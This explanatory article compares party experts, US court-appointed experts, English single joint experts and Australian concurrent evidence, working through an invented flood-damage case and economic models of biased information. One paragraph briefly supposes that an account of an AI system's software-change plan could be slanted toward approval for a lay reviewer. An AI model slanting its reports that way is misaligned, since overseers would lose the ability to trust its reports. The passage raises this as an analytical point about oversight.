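# Court-appointed neutral experts versus competing party experts

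## Why courts must choose between experts they cannot check

Courts in common-law countries usually learn about medicine, engineering or accounting from party experts, witnesses whom each side chooses, instructs and pays. The main alternative is a neutral expert, who acts for neither side. A US federal judge may appoint one, and in England opposing parties may share one. Australian courts often keep the party experts but have them testify together. All of these arrangements address the same problem. A court hears experts because the decision-maker, whether judge or jury, lacks their knowledge, but when the experts disagree, the decision-maker needs that same knowledge to choose between them.

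Disputes between experts are common in civil trials. Gross (1991), in *Expert Evidence*, analysed reports of 529 civil trials that ended in jury verdicts in California in 1985 and 1986. Experts testified in 86% of them, and in 57% of all the trials the jury heard opposing experts from the same general field, most often medicine. The figures are old and leave out every case that settled before a verdict, but they suggest that a jury in a civil trial should expect to decide between experts whose arguments it cannot fully follow.

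### Hand's argument and his remedy

The classic statement of the problem is Learned Hand's *Historical and practical considerations regarding expert testimony*, which appeared in the *Albany Medical Annals* in 1900 and the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901. Hand, later one of the best-known American judges, was then a lawyer in private practice. He described how early courts had either picked jurors who already knew the trade in question or called in skilled people to advise the court, which could take the advice or leave it. Experts began testifying before ordinary juries only later, and Hand thought this an anomaly. He argued that jurors cannot judge between two statements that each rest on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own", when the expert is called only because they lack that experience.

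Hand wrote that only people with specialised training could form a competent tribunal for specialist questions, but he proposed a milder remedy. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) quotes his proposal for a board of experts or a single expert, "not called by either side", to advise the jury on the general propositions of the field that bore on the case. In a poisoning trial, for example, the adviser might tell the jurors what dose of a drug kills and how quickly the body breaks it down, and the jurors would still decide whether the dead man had swallowed that much. Ten years after making this proposal, Hand, by then a federal trial judge, complained in a judgment that the courts still blundered along without "unpartisan and authoritative scientific assistance".

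Appointing a single neutral expert spares jurors from choosing between competing experts, but jurors who cannot tell which of two experts is right cannot tell whether a neutral one is right either. They have to trust whoever made the appointment. Dillon thinks neutral experts almost surely convey science better than partisan ones, but he accepts this objection, which he takes from the legal scholar Scott Brewer. Brewer argues that a lay decision-maker who receives an expert's knowledge second-hand still has no sound way to select the expert or to settle a disagreement among several.

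How far Hand's argument applies depends on what the experts disagree about. A lay person can often see that an expert has misquoted a document or contradicted her own earlier report once somebody points it out, but this kind of help does not do much when the experts disagree over how much weight a certain kind of study deserves. Some scholars doubt that the problem is as bad as Hand thought. Dillon cites a 2001 review in which Neil Vidmar and Shari Diamond found no evidence that juries are incompetent to evaluate expert testimony, though Dillon himself reads the research as more mixed.

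Judges cannot solve the problem either. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, federal judges have had to decide whether an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the testimony. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges described themselves as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses" (quoted in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*). They were probably right. Dillon reports a survey of 400 state judges in which 88% called falsifiability (whether a test could in principle show a claim to be wrong) a useful guide to scientific evidence, but only 6% showed a clear understanding of it.

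### What a trial offers in place of expertise

In a jury trial, the judge runs the hearing, rules on the law and decides which evidence the jurors may hear. The jurors, who are ordinary citizens, decide what happened. Without a jury, the judge does both jobs.

American, English and Australian courts follow adversarial procedure. Each side investigates the case and presents the evidence that helps it, and the judge acts mostly as an umpire. *The Proof of Guilt*, a book about the English criminal trial, lists the umpire's role first among the features that strike foreign lawyers as odd. Many of those lawyers come from countries with inquisitorial procedure, which is usual in continental Europe and in which the judge directs the inquiry, questions the witnesses and ordinarily picks the expert. Real systems mix the two, and a court-appointed expert in an American trial is in effect an inquisitorial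 element in an adversarial procedure. Gross dislikes how adversarial procedure treats experts, but grants that it leaves the investigation to the people with the strongest reason to investigate and limits the state's power over private disputes.

The chief test of a witness is cross-examination. After the side that called the witness has questioned her, the opposing lawyer does so, usually with leading questions that allow only a yes or a no. The American jurist John Henry Wigmore called this "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Gross is more skeptical, arguing that the cross-examiner wants to discredit the witness and put his own evidence before the jury, not to find out what she knows. Questions to an eyewitness have to stay close to what she saw, which limits the damage, but a lawyer can question an expert about the whole literature of her profession. Gross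 imagines a doctor who has found a fractured vertebra on an X-ray and must then listen while the lawyer reads out articles on how hard such X-rays are to interpret, without ever asking for her comment.

Rubinfeld and Cecil (2018) observe in *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* that an expert typically knows much more about the subject than the lawyer cross-examining her, and that the jurors know less than either. A practised witness may withstand the questioning even if her science is weak, while a novice with sound science may get flustered and fail to persuade the jury.

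If all this leaves the decision-maker undecided, the burden of proof determines which side loses. In a civil case the claimant must normally show that the claim is more likely true than not, and in a criminal case the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. So if two experts seem equally convincing on a point that the claimant has to prove, the claimant loses, and the court decides the case without learning which expert was right. The claimant's expert therefore has to persuade the court, whereas the defendant's may only need to keep it in doubt.

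### A careful judge goes wrong

Gross's main example is *Wells v. Ortho Pharmaceutical*, a 1980s case about a child with severe birth defects, which her family blamed on a spermicide her mother had used around the time of conception. Judge Marvin Shoob heard the case for two weeks without a jury, and the contested issues depended entirely on conflicting expert testimony.

Shoob explained at length how he had considered each expert's training and consistency, watched their demeanour and tone, and looked for motives. The family's main expert, Bruce Buehler, struck him as open and balanced. He gave little weight to Paul Stolley, a distinguished epidemiologist (a specialist in the occurrence and causes of disease), partly because Stolley sounded less certain under cross-examination than before. He also gave less credit to another defence expert, Robert Brent, because Brent sounded too certain.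 Shoob awarded the family $5.1 million. The appeal court reduced the award to about $4.7 million but otherwise upheld his decision.

According to Gross, the decision was wrong. Babies whose mothers used spermicides were no more likely than others to have birth defects, and in 1983 an advisory panel of the US Food and Drug Administration had concluded that manufacturers need not warn of such a risk. The experts who persuaded Shoob included four pharmacists and a specialist in birth defects, but no epidemiologist. The defence witnesses had conceded that nobody could rule out a small increase in risk, but that is true of many harmless products and is far from proof that this one caused an injury.

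Any procedure will produce some errors, so Gross does not base his case against the system on one. But Shoob was doing what common-law judges are supposed to do. Since he could not evaluate the epidemiology himself, he decided how far to trust the epidemiologist as a witness.

### Four reasons why two experts conflict

In the *Wells* trial, experts contradicted each other on a question that, according to Gross, was not seriously disputed outside the courtroom. In other trials, experts disagree because their field is divided. Both kinds of disagreement look the same to a judge or jury, who see qualified people contradicting each other, but a procedure that helps with one may not help with the other. At least four causes of disagreement need to be distinguished.

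Sometimes the science is unsettled and experts honestly disagree. In *Folkes v. Chadd*, an English case of the early 1780s, prominent engineers testified on both sides about whether an embankment had caused a harbour to deteriorate, and the question still has no definitive answer more than two centuries later. A neutral expert cannot resolve such a disagreement and may hide it. A judge in the American case *Scott v Spanjer Bros* warned that a court unaware of a field's rival schools may appoint a committed member of one, whose opinion then carries the prestige of the appointment.

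Two experts may also disagree because they answered different questions or worked from different files. Gross gives the example of a company accused of discriminating in both hiring and promotion. Its lawyers, worried about the promotion records, ask a statistician to look only at hiring and give her only the hiring records. An opposing statistician who has seen the promotion records reaches a much less favorable view of the company, yet both reports may be faultless. This kind of conflict is the easiest to resolve, because comparing the experts' instructions and data may be enough to explain it, and a lay person can do much of that comparison.

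Selection is harder to see. An eyewitness must have been there, but almost any qualified practitioner can serve as an expert, so a lawyer can keep looking until one gives a helpful opinion. Rubinfeld and Cecil point out that a party can drop an expert whose conclusions it dislikes and hire another, usually without the opponent or the court ever knowing. This can mislead a jury even when every expert is honest. Suppose one specialist in twenty holds a minority view. A lawyer who consults fifty specialists at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one who holds it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The jury then hears one expert on each side, even though the profession divides nineteen to one.

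Lawyers also choose experts for their manner. Gross quotes an attorney who liked his experts to be about fifty, with some grey hair, a tweedy jacket and a pipe. In an unselected group of experts, those with confidence and good credentials might well be right more often. Gross argues that once lawyers choose experts for those qualities, the qualities are no longer evidence of much. Yet someone in Shoob's position has to rely on them.

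The last cause is bias that develops after hiring. An expert spends paid hours preparing with the lawyers, gets much of her information from them, expects an attack from the other side and may hope for more work. Gross thinks this draws her into the team, and he cites a practitioner's article advising lawyers not to press an expert for a conclusion until she knows the case thoroughly and has become an advocate of the client's cause. *Expert Witnesses, Adversarial Bias, and the (Partial) Failure of the Daubert Revolution* (Bernstein, 2007) distinguishes the conscious bias of the "hired gun", the unconscious bias of other paid experts, and the effect of shopping for experts. Stricter ethical duties might restrain an expert who knows she is shading her opinion, but they will do little about one who sincerely believes it, and nothing about the candidates whom the lawyer interviewed and turned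 away. Only measurement can settle how much experts' opinions drift after hiring, and researchers have attempted it.

Even when experts agree, they may be wrong. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, describes how arson investigators relied for decades on nearly two dozen supposed signs of arson, until tests showed that the signs could not distinguish arson from accidental fires. He adds that when one side has much easier access to a kind of expert, the lack of an opposing expert makes it seem that there is nothing to dispute.

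### Beyond the courtroom, and how to compare procedures

Gross saw that the problem extends beyond litigation. Patients choosing between treatments and legislatures considering weapons systems also have to act on information they cannot fully understand. So does a person without technical training who must approve or reject an AI system's plan, such as a long series of changes to a hospital's software. This reviewer cannot assess the changes directly and so relies on a summary or assessment written for non-experts, which a second account may contradict. The accounts may conflict because the effects of the changes are uncertain, because each account covers different parts of the plan, because somebody picked the more favourable of several drafts, or because whatever produced one of them had come to favour approval. Like a juror, the reviewer sees only that the accounts differ, but may not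 have the opposing side that exposes a weak account in court or the settled rule that tells a juror what to do when still in doubt.

The procedures can be compared on four measures. The first is accuracy, or how often the decision-maker reaches the right answer. It is the hardest to apply, because outside an experiment somebody has to know the right answer independently. Dillon notes that many studies of jurors count it as an improvement when jurors decide as a judge would, but this agreement does not show that either was correct. Undue deference means giving an opinion more weight than its grounds deserve, for instance because the court appointed the expert. It is separate from accuracy, since a decision-maker can defer unduly and still be right by luck.

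Cost includes delay as well as fees, and it matters who pays. Two party experts often duplicate each other's work, which appointing one neutral expert avoids, but it also removes the person with the best reason to look for the first expert's mistakes. The fourth yardstick is therefore whether errors come to light, during the case or after it. The error in *Wells* came to light because Shoob published his reasons, and medical journals and the *New York Times* attacked them. A jury would have returned a verdict without reasons, so nobody could have traced how it reached its decision.

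## How the three procedures work

This section compares the three procedures using an invented dispute. A water main bursts and floods a factory, and the owner sues the water company. The company admits responsibility, so the two sides disagree only about the cost of the damage. The owner's engineer puts it at $2 million and the company's engineer at $200,000.

Both engineers allow 100,000 for cleaning and rewiring. The owner's engineer adds 600,000 to replace the machinery, because the owner's lawyers told him to assume that it had stood in water for three days. The company's lawyers told their engineer to assume six hours, so she allows only 100,000 to repair it. The rest of the gap is over the cracked factory floor. The owner's engineer believes that the flood washed out the soil underneath, and allows 1.3 million for a new floor and foundations. The company's engineer believes the cracks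 are years old and allows nothing. The engineers therefore disagree about the machinery because they were told to assume different facts, and about the floor because they interpret the same cracks differently.

### The ordinary contest

In the ordinary procedure, where each party calls its own expert, the owner presents his case first. His engineer explains the 2 million under questioning by the owner's lawyer, and the company's lawyer then cross-examines the engineer. The company's engineer testifies after the owner's side has finished, which may be days later, and neither engineer has to answer the other directly.

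A competent cross-examiner would probably discover why the machinery figures differ, and people who were at the factory could then testify about how long the water stayed. The dispute over the floor is harder to resolve. The owner has the burden of proof, so if the engineers seem equally convincing about the cracks, he should get nothing for them. Jurors who could not follow the engineering might instead settle near the midpoint, at 1.1 million, although neither engineer supports that figure.

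### The court-appointed expert in the United States

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence dates from 1975 and lets a federal judge appoint an expert. The committee that drafted it worried that parties shopped for experts, that some experts sold their opinions, and that many reputable experts avoided litigation. The committee knew that judges seldom made such appointments, but thought party experts would be more careful if they knew the judge could call someone else.

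The process starts with an order to show cause, which gives the parties a chance to explain why the judge should not appoint an expert. The judge can issue the order at a party's request or on her own initiative. In *Court-Appointed Experts*, a guide for the Federal Judicial Center (the research agency of the federal courts), Willging (1986) describes a case in which the judge named a candidate in the order and asked both sides to propose directions for the candidate's study. A judge who has no candidate in mind can ask the parties for nominations.

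A tenfold gap like the one between the two engineers is a common reason to consider appointing an expert. Willging cites an appeals court that recommended considering an appointment in a dispute over the size of a damages claim, where the parties' experts showed "extreme variation". The appeals judges thought that a court-appointed witness would be "unconcerned with either promoting or attacking a particular estimate". But the trial judge may always decline. Another federal court accepted that a judge could refuse because another expert would only add another opinion.

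The judge may appoint someone the parties agree on, someone of her own choosing, or several people, as long as each appointee agrees to serve. In the 1980s, a local rule in the federal court in Kansas required the judge to accept any expert the parties agreed on, which gave them a reason to agree. In another method, which Willging found in a manual for judges, a professional society supplies a list of willing candidates, each side strikes out some names, and the judge picks from the rest.

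The judge must then tell the expert what to do, either in writing, with a copy in the court's file, or at a conference the parties can join, so that both sides know what she has asked. Willging concludes that the parties should not approach the expert privately either. In one criminal case, the judge and a law clerk telephoned the expert to describe the defendant's behaviour in court. The court record noted the call, and the defence had a chance to cross-examine the expert. The appeals court found no reason to reverse, but advised judges to hold such conversations on the record with all the lawyers participating.

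The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of expert. An engineer told only to value the flood damage might make her own assumption about the machinery without mentioning it. Some judges therefore ask the parties to draft a statement of the technical issues. Others let the party experts attend the conference, where they may settle some of their differences before the new expert starts work.

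The expert must disclose any findings to the parties. Any party may depose her, which means questioning her under oath before trial. The judge or any party may call her as a witness, and every party may cross-examine her, including the one that called her. Lawyers ordinarily cannot ask leading questions of a witness they have called, so this last provision exposes the court-appointed expert to hostile questioning from all sides. The judge decides when the expert reports. An early report lets the parties prepare, but Willging notes that a judge may want the expert to hear the party experts testify before commenting on their testimony.

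The judge sets the expert's fee. The fee comes from public funds in criminal cases and in civil cases about compensation for property the government has taken. In other civil cases, the parties pay it in the shares and at the time the judge directs. It then becomes part of the costs of the case, which a court may order the loser to pay.

The judge also decides whether to tell the jury that the court appointed the expert. Disclosure was controversial from the start because critics thought jurors would treat such a witness as infallible. One federal judge warned in 1980 that the appointment could turn a trial by jury into a "trial by witness". But keeping the appointment secret is awkward because somebody has to call the expert and question her first, and Willging points out that the rule contains no instructions for doing so without revealing who chose her.

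Finally, the parties keep the right to call their own experts. In the flood case, the judge might appoint an engineer and tell her in writing to value the machinery on both assumptions and to say what caused the cracks. Suppose she finds that the flood undermined one corner of the floor, which will cost 300,000 to repair. Her total is then 500,000 if the machinery stood in water for six hours and 1 million if it stood there for three days. Her report separates the engineering from the question of how long the machinery stood in water, which the jury can settle by listening to ordinary witnesses. But the owner's engineer and the company's engineer still testify, so the jury hears three opinions about the floor, including one from an engineer neither side chose.

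### Advisers who do not testify

A judge who needs help understanding the evidence, but doesn't need another witness, can appoint a technical adviser. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center distinguish this adviser, who consults with the judge while she is reaching her decision, from the expert under Rule 706, whose role is to testify. No written rule of evidence governs the adviser. Judges appoint one under their inherent authority, meaning the powers a court has simply because it needs them to do its work.

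*Reilly v. United States*, the leading case, concerned a child injured at birth. The trial judge had to estimate her lost lifetime earnings. After seeking approval from the courts' administrative office and the chief judge of the appeals court, he telephoned a Dr Feldman of Brown University and said he wanted an adviser who would be a member of the judicial staff. He mentioned only an infant injured at birth and a calculation of lost earnings, but Feldman asked, correctly, whether the child was Heather Reilly. In a small field, a judge may not be able to find an expert who doesn't already know of the case.

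An appeals court held in 1988 that Rule 706 does not apply to technical advisers, because they give no evidence, but said judges should use them only in exceptional cases. In 2002 another appeals court approved the use of an adviser in a patent case, with limits meant to prevent "undue influence" (McDermott Will & Emery, *Court Use of Independent Technical Advisor Found to Be Proper*, 2002).

The parties have much less protection against an adviser's mistakes than against a witness's. If an adviser told the judge in private that floods rarely wash out soil under a concrete floor, the factory owner could not cross-examine him about it and might never learn he had said it. Willging describes a case in which the expert's role fell somewhere between adviser and witness. The parties waived their right to see the expert's report so that the expert could report directly to the judge.

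### The single joint expert in England

An American judge uses Rule 706 to add an expert, while an English judge usually orders a single joint expert to avoid having two. Civil courts in England and Wales follow the Civil Procedure Rules, which cover experts in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*. Rule 35.1 restricts expert evidence to what is reasonably required to resolve the case, and parties need the court's permission to rely on an expert. Juries are rare in English civil trials, so a judge nearly always decides the case.

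Under rule 35.3, every expert, whether party-appointed or joint, has a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay her. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) offers a test of independence: whether the expert would give the same opinion if another party gave her the same instructions. This test would not detect the problem with the machinery in the flood case, because the engineers' instructions differed and each engineer could pass.

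If two or more parties want expert evidence on an issue, rule 35.7 allows the judge to direct that one expert provide it for all of them. If the parties cannot agree on an expert, the judge may choose one from a list they have prepared or decide on another way of selecting one. If the court allows expert evidence in a lower-value claim, it will normally allow only one expert on each issue.

In larger cases the judge has to weigh the matter up. The Ministry of Justice publishes a supplement to the rules, Practice Direction 35, which lists what she should consider:

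- whether separate experts would be proportionate to the amount in dispute, its importance to the parties and the complexity of the issue
- whether a joint expert would probably be quicker and cheaper
- whether the evidence concerns responsibility, causation or the amount of damages
- whether the field is well established and unlikely to be in dispute, or experts in it probably hold a range of opinions
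- whether one party already has an expert, and whether written questions to that expert would spare the other party from hiring another
- whether questions to a joint expert might leave points untested before trial
- whether the lawyers need to confer with experts and other witnesses in a way that makes a joint expert impractical
- whether a party's right to keep its communications confidential makes a joint expert unsuitable.

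In the flood case, these factors favour a joint expert on some issues and separate experts on others. Pricing repairs to machinery is routine work that a joint expert could easily do. But 1.3 million depends on the cause of the cracks, and engineers may well disagree about it, so the judge might allow each side its own engineer on that issue. She can divide the case because rule 35.7 applies issue by issue. She might instead order a joint engineer for the whole valuation.

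The owner and the company should try to agree on the joint engineer's instructions. If they cannot, rule 35.8 lets each send its own, with a copy to the other side. The owner tells her to assume three days of flooding, and the company tells her to assume six hours. Under the judiciary's guidance, she writes a single report with a separate opinion on each assumption and leaves the court to decide what happened. Unless the judge directs otherwise, each party is liable for her whole fee, so she can recover it from either. The judge may cap the fee before she starts.

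After the joint expert's report arrives, each party has 28 days to put written questions to her under rule 35.6. It may do this only once, and only to clarify the report, unless the judge or the other side agrees to more. Her answers become part of the report. Joint experts do not normally give oral evidence, but if one does, all the parties may question her.

Each party can keep its original engineer as an adviser behind the scenes, for example to suggest written questions, but it cannot recover his fee from the other side even if it wins. This favours the party with more money. The company may be able to afford an engineer to look for weaknesses in the joint report, while a less wealthy owner may have to rely on a lawyer.

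English judges can also appoint an assessor, whose role resembles that of the American technical adviser. The parties get more warning than in the United States, because Practice Direction 35 requires the court to give them the proposed assessor's name and qualifications at least 21 days before the appointment. They may object, and they receive a copy of any report the assessor writes, but they cannot question the assessor.

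### No private meetings: Peet v Mid-Kent

A joint expert works for both sides, so a private conversation with either one could undermine the expert's neutrality. The Court of Appeal considered this problem in *Peet v Mid-Kent Healthcare NHS Trust* (2001). The claimant was a child born with severe disabilities, and the hospital trust had agreed to pay 95% of the full claim. Seven non-medical joint experts were to report on how much that would be. According to isurv's *Peet v Mid-Kent Healthcare NHS Trust*, the child's solicitors wanted to meet these experts without the trust's lawyers because they thought the lawyers' presence would inhibit and traumatise the claimants.

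The court refused. Lord Woolf, whose reforms had brought the joint expert into general use, held that both sides must know exactly what information reaches a joint expert, and that neither side could test her views in the other's absence. A party may meet the expert alone only if all the other parties agree in writing or, under the judiciary's later guidance, if the court directs it. The experts could still ask one another for information they needed for their reports.

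According to the Law Gazette's *Medical negligence* column on the decision, Lord Woolf also thought that the joint report should normally be the only evidence on the issues it covers and that cross-examination should be kept to a minimum. So an English joint expert faces much less questioning than a court-appointed expert under Rule 706, whom every party may depose and cross-examine. If the joint engineer is wrong about the floor, written questions may be the only way to expose the mistake.

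The judge does not have to accept the joint expert's opinion. In *HJ v Burton*, discussed in Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 99* (2018), a party complained on appeal that the trial judge had rejected a joint expert's evidence and preferred that of others. The appeal judge found nothing wrong with this and declined to treat a joint report as binding.

### When a party may bring in its own expert: Daniels v Walker

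A party that dislikes the joint report can ask for permission to use its own expert. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), a road accident had severely injured the claimant, and the parties disagreed about whether the injuries required full-time or part-time care. They jointly instructed an occupational therapist. The defendant was unhappy with her recommendations and wanted another expert to examine the claimant. The trial judge refused, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision.

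Lord Woolf described the joint report as the first step in obtaining expert evidence, and hoped that in most cases it would also be the last. In a substantial case, a party that has "reasons which are not fanciful" for wanting more information before deciding whether to challenge the report should normally be able to get it, subject to the court's discretion. Where the sum is modest, the party may be limited to a written question. Permission to obtain a second report does not include permission to use it at trial. isurv's *Daniels v Walker* describes the sequence: the party asks questions or obtains its own report, the experts meet to try to agree, and the court then decides what evidence to hear. Oral evidence from rival experts is a last resort because it is expensive.

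Judges have disagreed about how easily a party should get permission to use a second expert. *'For Reasons Which Are Not Fanciful'*, an article about financial disputes in divorce, collects the later decisions. In *Kay*, a 2007 case, the judge would allow a second expert only in exceptional circumstances and compared the grievance each side would feel if it lost the application. In *Bulic v Harwoods* (2012), a car owner and the defendants disagreed about why an engine had failed. The owner lost confidence in the joint expert and, a week before the trial, asked to use his own. Mr Justice Eady allowed it on appeal because the question was technical and the case depended on it.

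Eady added that a court would probably gain more from comparing two experts on a technical question than on a matter of personal judgement and general impression. This is in tension with Hand's argument about lay tribunals, but both may be right. A second expert can expose a mistake that the judge would not have noticed alone, but she may still be unable to tell which expert made it.

A big difference between two valuations is not enough to get permission. In *BY v GC [2025] EWFC 226*, a divorce case, the judge refused to let the husband rely on an expert who valued the main business interests at over £7 million less than the joint expert did. The following year, a judge in the Court of Protection, which deals with people who may be unable to make their own decisions, kept the joint expert but let some of the parties obtain a further report on whether a wealthy elderly man could make his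 own decisions. According to the Expert Witness Institute, one of the judge's reasons was that the whole case depended on the answer. Family courts and the Court of Protection have their own rules, so neither decision would bind the judge in the flood case.

The factory owner would have a fairly strong application under *Daniels* to call his own engineer, because he claims 1.3 million for a floor for which the joint engineer has allowed 300,000, and the question is technical and decides most of the case. If the judge grants it, she may have to let the company call an engineer as well, and the court would then hear rival experts in addition to the joint one. This resembles Rule 706, except that under Rule 706 the parties don't need the judge's permission to call their own experts.

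### Concurrent evidence in Australia

Concurrent evidence keeps the owner's engineer and the company's engineer but changes how they testify. Australian judges were using it by the 1980s. The Federal Court of Australia's *Expert Evidence Practice Note (GPN-EXPT)* (2016) gives the most detailed official description, and the court's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) refers experts back to it. The parties choose and pay their experts as usual, and must raise the possibility of concurrent evidence with the judge early in the case.

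Much of the work takes place before the hearing. The judge may order the experts to confer, and the parties' lawyers do not attend unless the judge orders otherwise. A court official or another suitable person can facilitate. If the experts work from a list of issues, its wording must not favour either side. A code of conduct requires each expert to exercise independent judgement and to ignore any request to withhold agreement.

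The judge may hold this conference after the experts have delivered their reports, to prepare for the hearing, or she may have them exchange drafts and meet before they reach a final opinion. An expert who changes her mind at the draft stage does not have to disown a report she has already signed.

After the conference the experts normally write a joint statement, which the Federal Court of Australia calls a joint report. It sets out where they agree, partly agree and disagree, with short reasons. The court's sample instructions, *Draft Instructions for Expert Conferences*, require the experts to keep their drafts from the parties' lawyers even after the conference has ended.

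The joint statement would narrow the flood case to two questions. The engineers agree on 100,000 for cleaning and rewiring. They also find that they agree about the machinery, which will cost 100,000 if it was in water for six hours and 600,000 if it was there for three days. How long it was in water is a question of fact worth 500,000, which ordinary witnesses can answer. The other question, worth 1.3 million, is an engineering one about the floor.

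In Oxera's *Using the 'hot tub'*, an Australian judge recalls experts who disagreed because each had used the assumptions of the side paying them. Nobody had asked whether they would agree if they used the same assumptions, so they argued about the assumptions, although they had no first-hand knowledge of the facts.

The hearing often takes place after both sides' ordinary witnesses have finished, so the judge in the flood case will already have heard how long the factory was under water. Under the guidelines attached to the practice note, the judge explains the procedure, and the experts take the oath together and sit together, in the witness box or elsewhere in the courtroom. Each expert may then summarise her opinion and describe the main points of disagreement in her own words. Experts rarely get to do this in an ordinary trial, because they speak only in answer to a lawyer's questions.

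The joint statement or list of issues is the agenda. On each issue, the judge and the lawyers question the experts, who may comment on each other's answers and, if the judge thinks it appropriate, question each other. The lawyers keep the right to cross-examine. If a lawyer wants to pursue a point with a single expert in the traditional way, the judge may allow it and then ask the other expert to comment. At the end, the experts may sum up their views, particularly if something has changed.

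When the agenda reaches the floor, the company's engineer might ask why, if the flood washed out the soil, test drilling found a gap under only one corner. The owner's engineer might admit that some of the other cracks could be older and reduce his figure to 700,000. The company's engineer still allows nothing for the floor. The judge, who is not an engineer, has to choose between them, but she has heard each answer the other's best point, and the amount in dispute over the floor has fallen by almost half. A forceful engineer could also talk a hesitant one out of a correct opinion, so the guidelines make the judge responsible for stopping one expert from overwhelming another.

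The Federal Court does not consider concurrent evidence suitable for every case. Its guidelines mention patent cases that depend entirely on conflicts within a field of expertise, where the method may not help the judge. It also does nothing to stop a party from shopping for its expert beforehand.

State courts in New South Wales follow much the same practice. The state's civil procedure rules let a judge direct experts to confer, write a joint statement and testify together. ExpertsDirect, a firm that finds experts for lawyers, uses the nickname "hot-tubbing" for the method in its client guide, *Guide to Concurrent Evidence in New South Wales*.

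### The English version of concurrent evidence

English courts have adopted both halves of the Australian method. Under rule 35.12, a judge may direct the experts to discuss the issues and write a joint statement. Practice Direction 35 keeps lawyers out of the discussion unless the court orders otherwise or everyone agrees, and an expert doesn't need her client's permission to sign the statement. The Expert Witness Institute's *Meetings between Experts* quotes King's Bench Division guidance that forbids lawyers to negotiate or draft it. Nobody may refer at trial to what the experts said in their discussion unless the parties agree, which makes it safer for an expert to concede a point or try out an idea. The parties may also reject what their experts have agreed, so the company could still dispute the cost of cleaning, though its own engineer's signature would make that difficult.

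Paragraph 11 of the practice direction covers the hearing and gives the judge a more fixed role than the Australian guidelines do. She starts each issue on the agenda by asking the experts in turn for their views. She may question them herself and invite each to comment on the other's evidence or to ask questions. The lawyers ask their questions only after this, to test or clarify an expert's view or to bring out something the discussion has missed. At the end, the judge may summarise the experts' positions and ask them to confirm or correct her summary, whereas in Australia the experts do the summarising. The English method shows whether the judge has understood the experts. If she wrongly says that both engineers blame the flood for the damaged corner, the one who disagrees can correct her before she writes her judgment.

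An English judge can also choose a halfway course in which the experts testify one after another on each issue. The owner's engineer and then the company's engineer would testify about the machinery before either discussed the floor. The lawyers would question them as usual, but the judge would hear the competing answers close together.

The table compares the arrangements as they would usually apply to the flood case.

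| | Ordinary contest | Rule 706 (United States) | Single joint expert (England) | Concurrent evidence (Australia and England) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the expert? | Each party | The judge, often from the parties' nominations | The parties together, or the judge or another method she directs if they cannot agree | Each party |
| Who instructs the expert? | Each party's lawyers | The judge, in writing or at a conference open to the parties | The parties, jointly or separately with copies to each other | Each party's lawyers; the judge may also order a conference and a joint statement |
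| Who pays? | Each party pays its own expert | In most civil cases, the parties in shares that the judge sets; in some cases, public funds | The parties, each liable for the whole fee unless the judge directs otherwise | Each party pays its own expert |
| Who questions the expert? | Mainly the lawyers, in turn | Every party, before and at trial | The parties, usually once and in writing | The judge, the lawyers and the other expert |
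| Do rival experts remain? | Yes | Yes, if the parties call them | Usually not, unless the judge gives permission | Yes |

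## What theory predicts about rival and neutral experts

Economists have modelled the choice between rival and neutral experts as a problem of getting information from people with a stake in the answer. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about whether the decision-maker can check a claim and what it costs to gather evidence.

### When each side can prove what it knows

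*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) makes the best-known argument for competition. In its model, the parties may keep quiet or speak vaguely, but they cannot say anything false. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) gives the example of a seller who truthfully reports that a product meets one standard but doesn't mention that it fails a stricter one.

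A sophisticated decision-maker can handle this seller without hearing from a competitor by assuming that the product fails every standard he leaves out. That assumption gives any seller whose product passes a standard a reason to say so. But she has to know which standards exist and what the seller wants her to do, and a juror who has never heard of the stricter standard will not notice that he left it out.

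Competition can make up for this ignorance. Suppose the jurors in the flood case believe everything they hear and infer nothing from silence. Each extra dollar of damages helps the owner and hurts the company. If the jurors are about to award too much, the company gains by proving whatever fact they have missed, and if they are about to award too little, the owner does. The parties therefore keep disclosing facts until the award is right. Gentzkow and Kamenica state the condition for this result, which is that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

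The argument also requires that the parties know the truth and can prove it easily, and that the decision-maker can recognise a proof. This is plausible for the machinery. A dated photograph of a dry factory, taken seven hours after the pipe burst, would rule out three days of flooding, and any juror could understand it. It is much less plausible for the floor, where the proof would be an engineering argument that the jurors cannot check. The condition about the parties' interests can fail too, because if both engineers rely on the same unreliable drilling test, neither side may want to attack it.

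### When the decision-maker cannot check the claims

If experts with opposed interests can lie freely, their testimony conveys nothing, because each will say whatever helps his side. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Costly Talk*, studies a case between this one and one in which nobody can lie. Two informed parties report a number to a decision-maker, and a false report burdens its sender more the further it is from the truth, perhaps through the effort it takes or the damage to his reputation.

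Zero is the point at which the decision-maker should switch from one choice to the other. In the flood case, a positive number could mean that the company should pay for a new floor, and a negative number that it should not. When the true number is far from zero, both parties report it honestly, because a lie large enough to change the decision would cost them more than they would gain. When the number is close to zero, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. A decision-maker who hears one positive and one negative report knows that at least one is false, but often cannot tell which. If the parties are equally biased and face equal costs of lying, her best strategy is to follow the more extreme report, though she will sometimes be wrong.

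Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, use the same model to ask whether two biased sources are better than one. They have news outlets in mind, but mention expert advice and adversarial trials as other applications. In one of their examples, the penalty for a lie is the square of its size, and the source wants a positive decision whenever the true number is above −1. If the decision-maker is fairly trusting, the source misleads her whenever the number is between about −0.39 and zero. Adding an equally biased source on the other side prevents some of these errors and creates new ones when the number is slightly above zero, but her decisions improve overall. If the two sources are unequal, adding the second reliably helps only when its penalty for lying is high enough.

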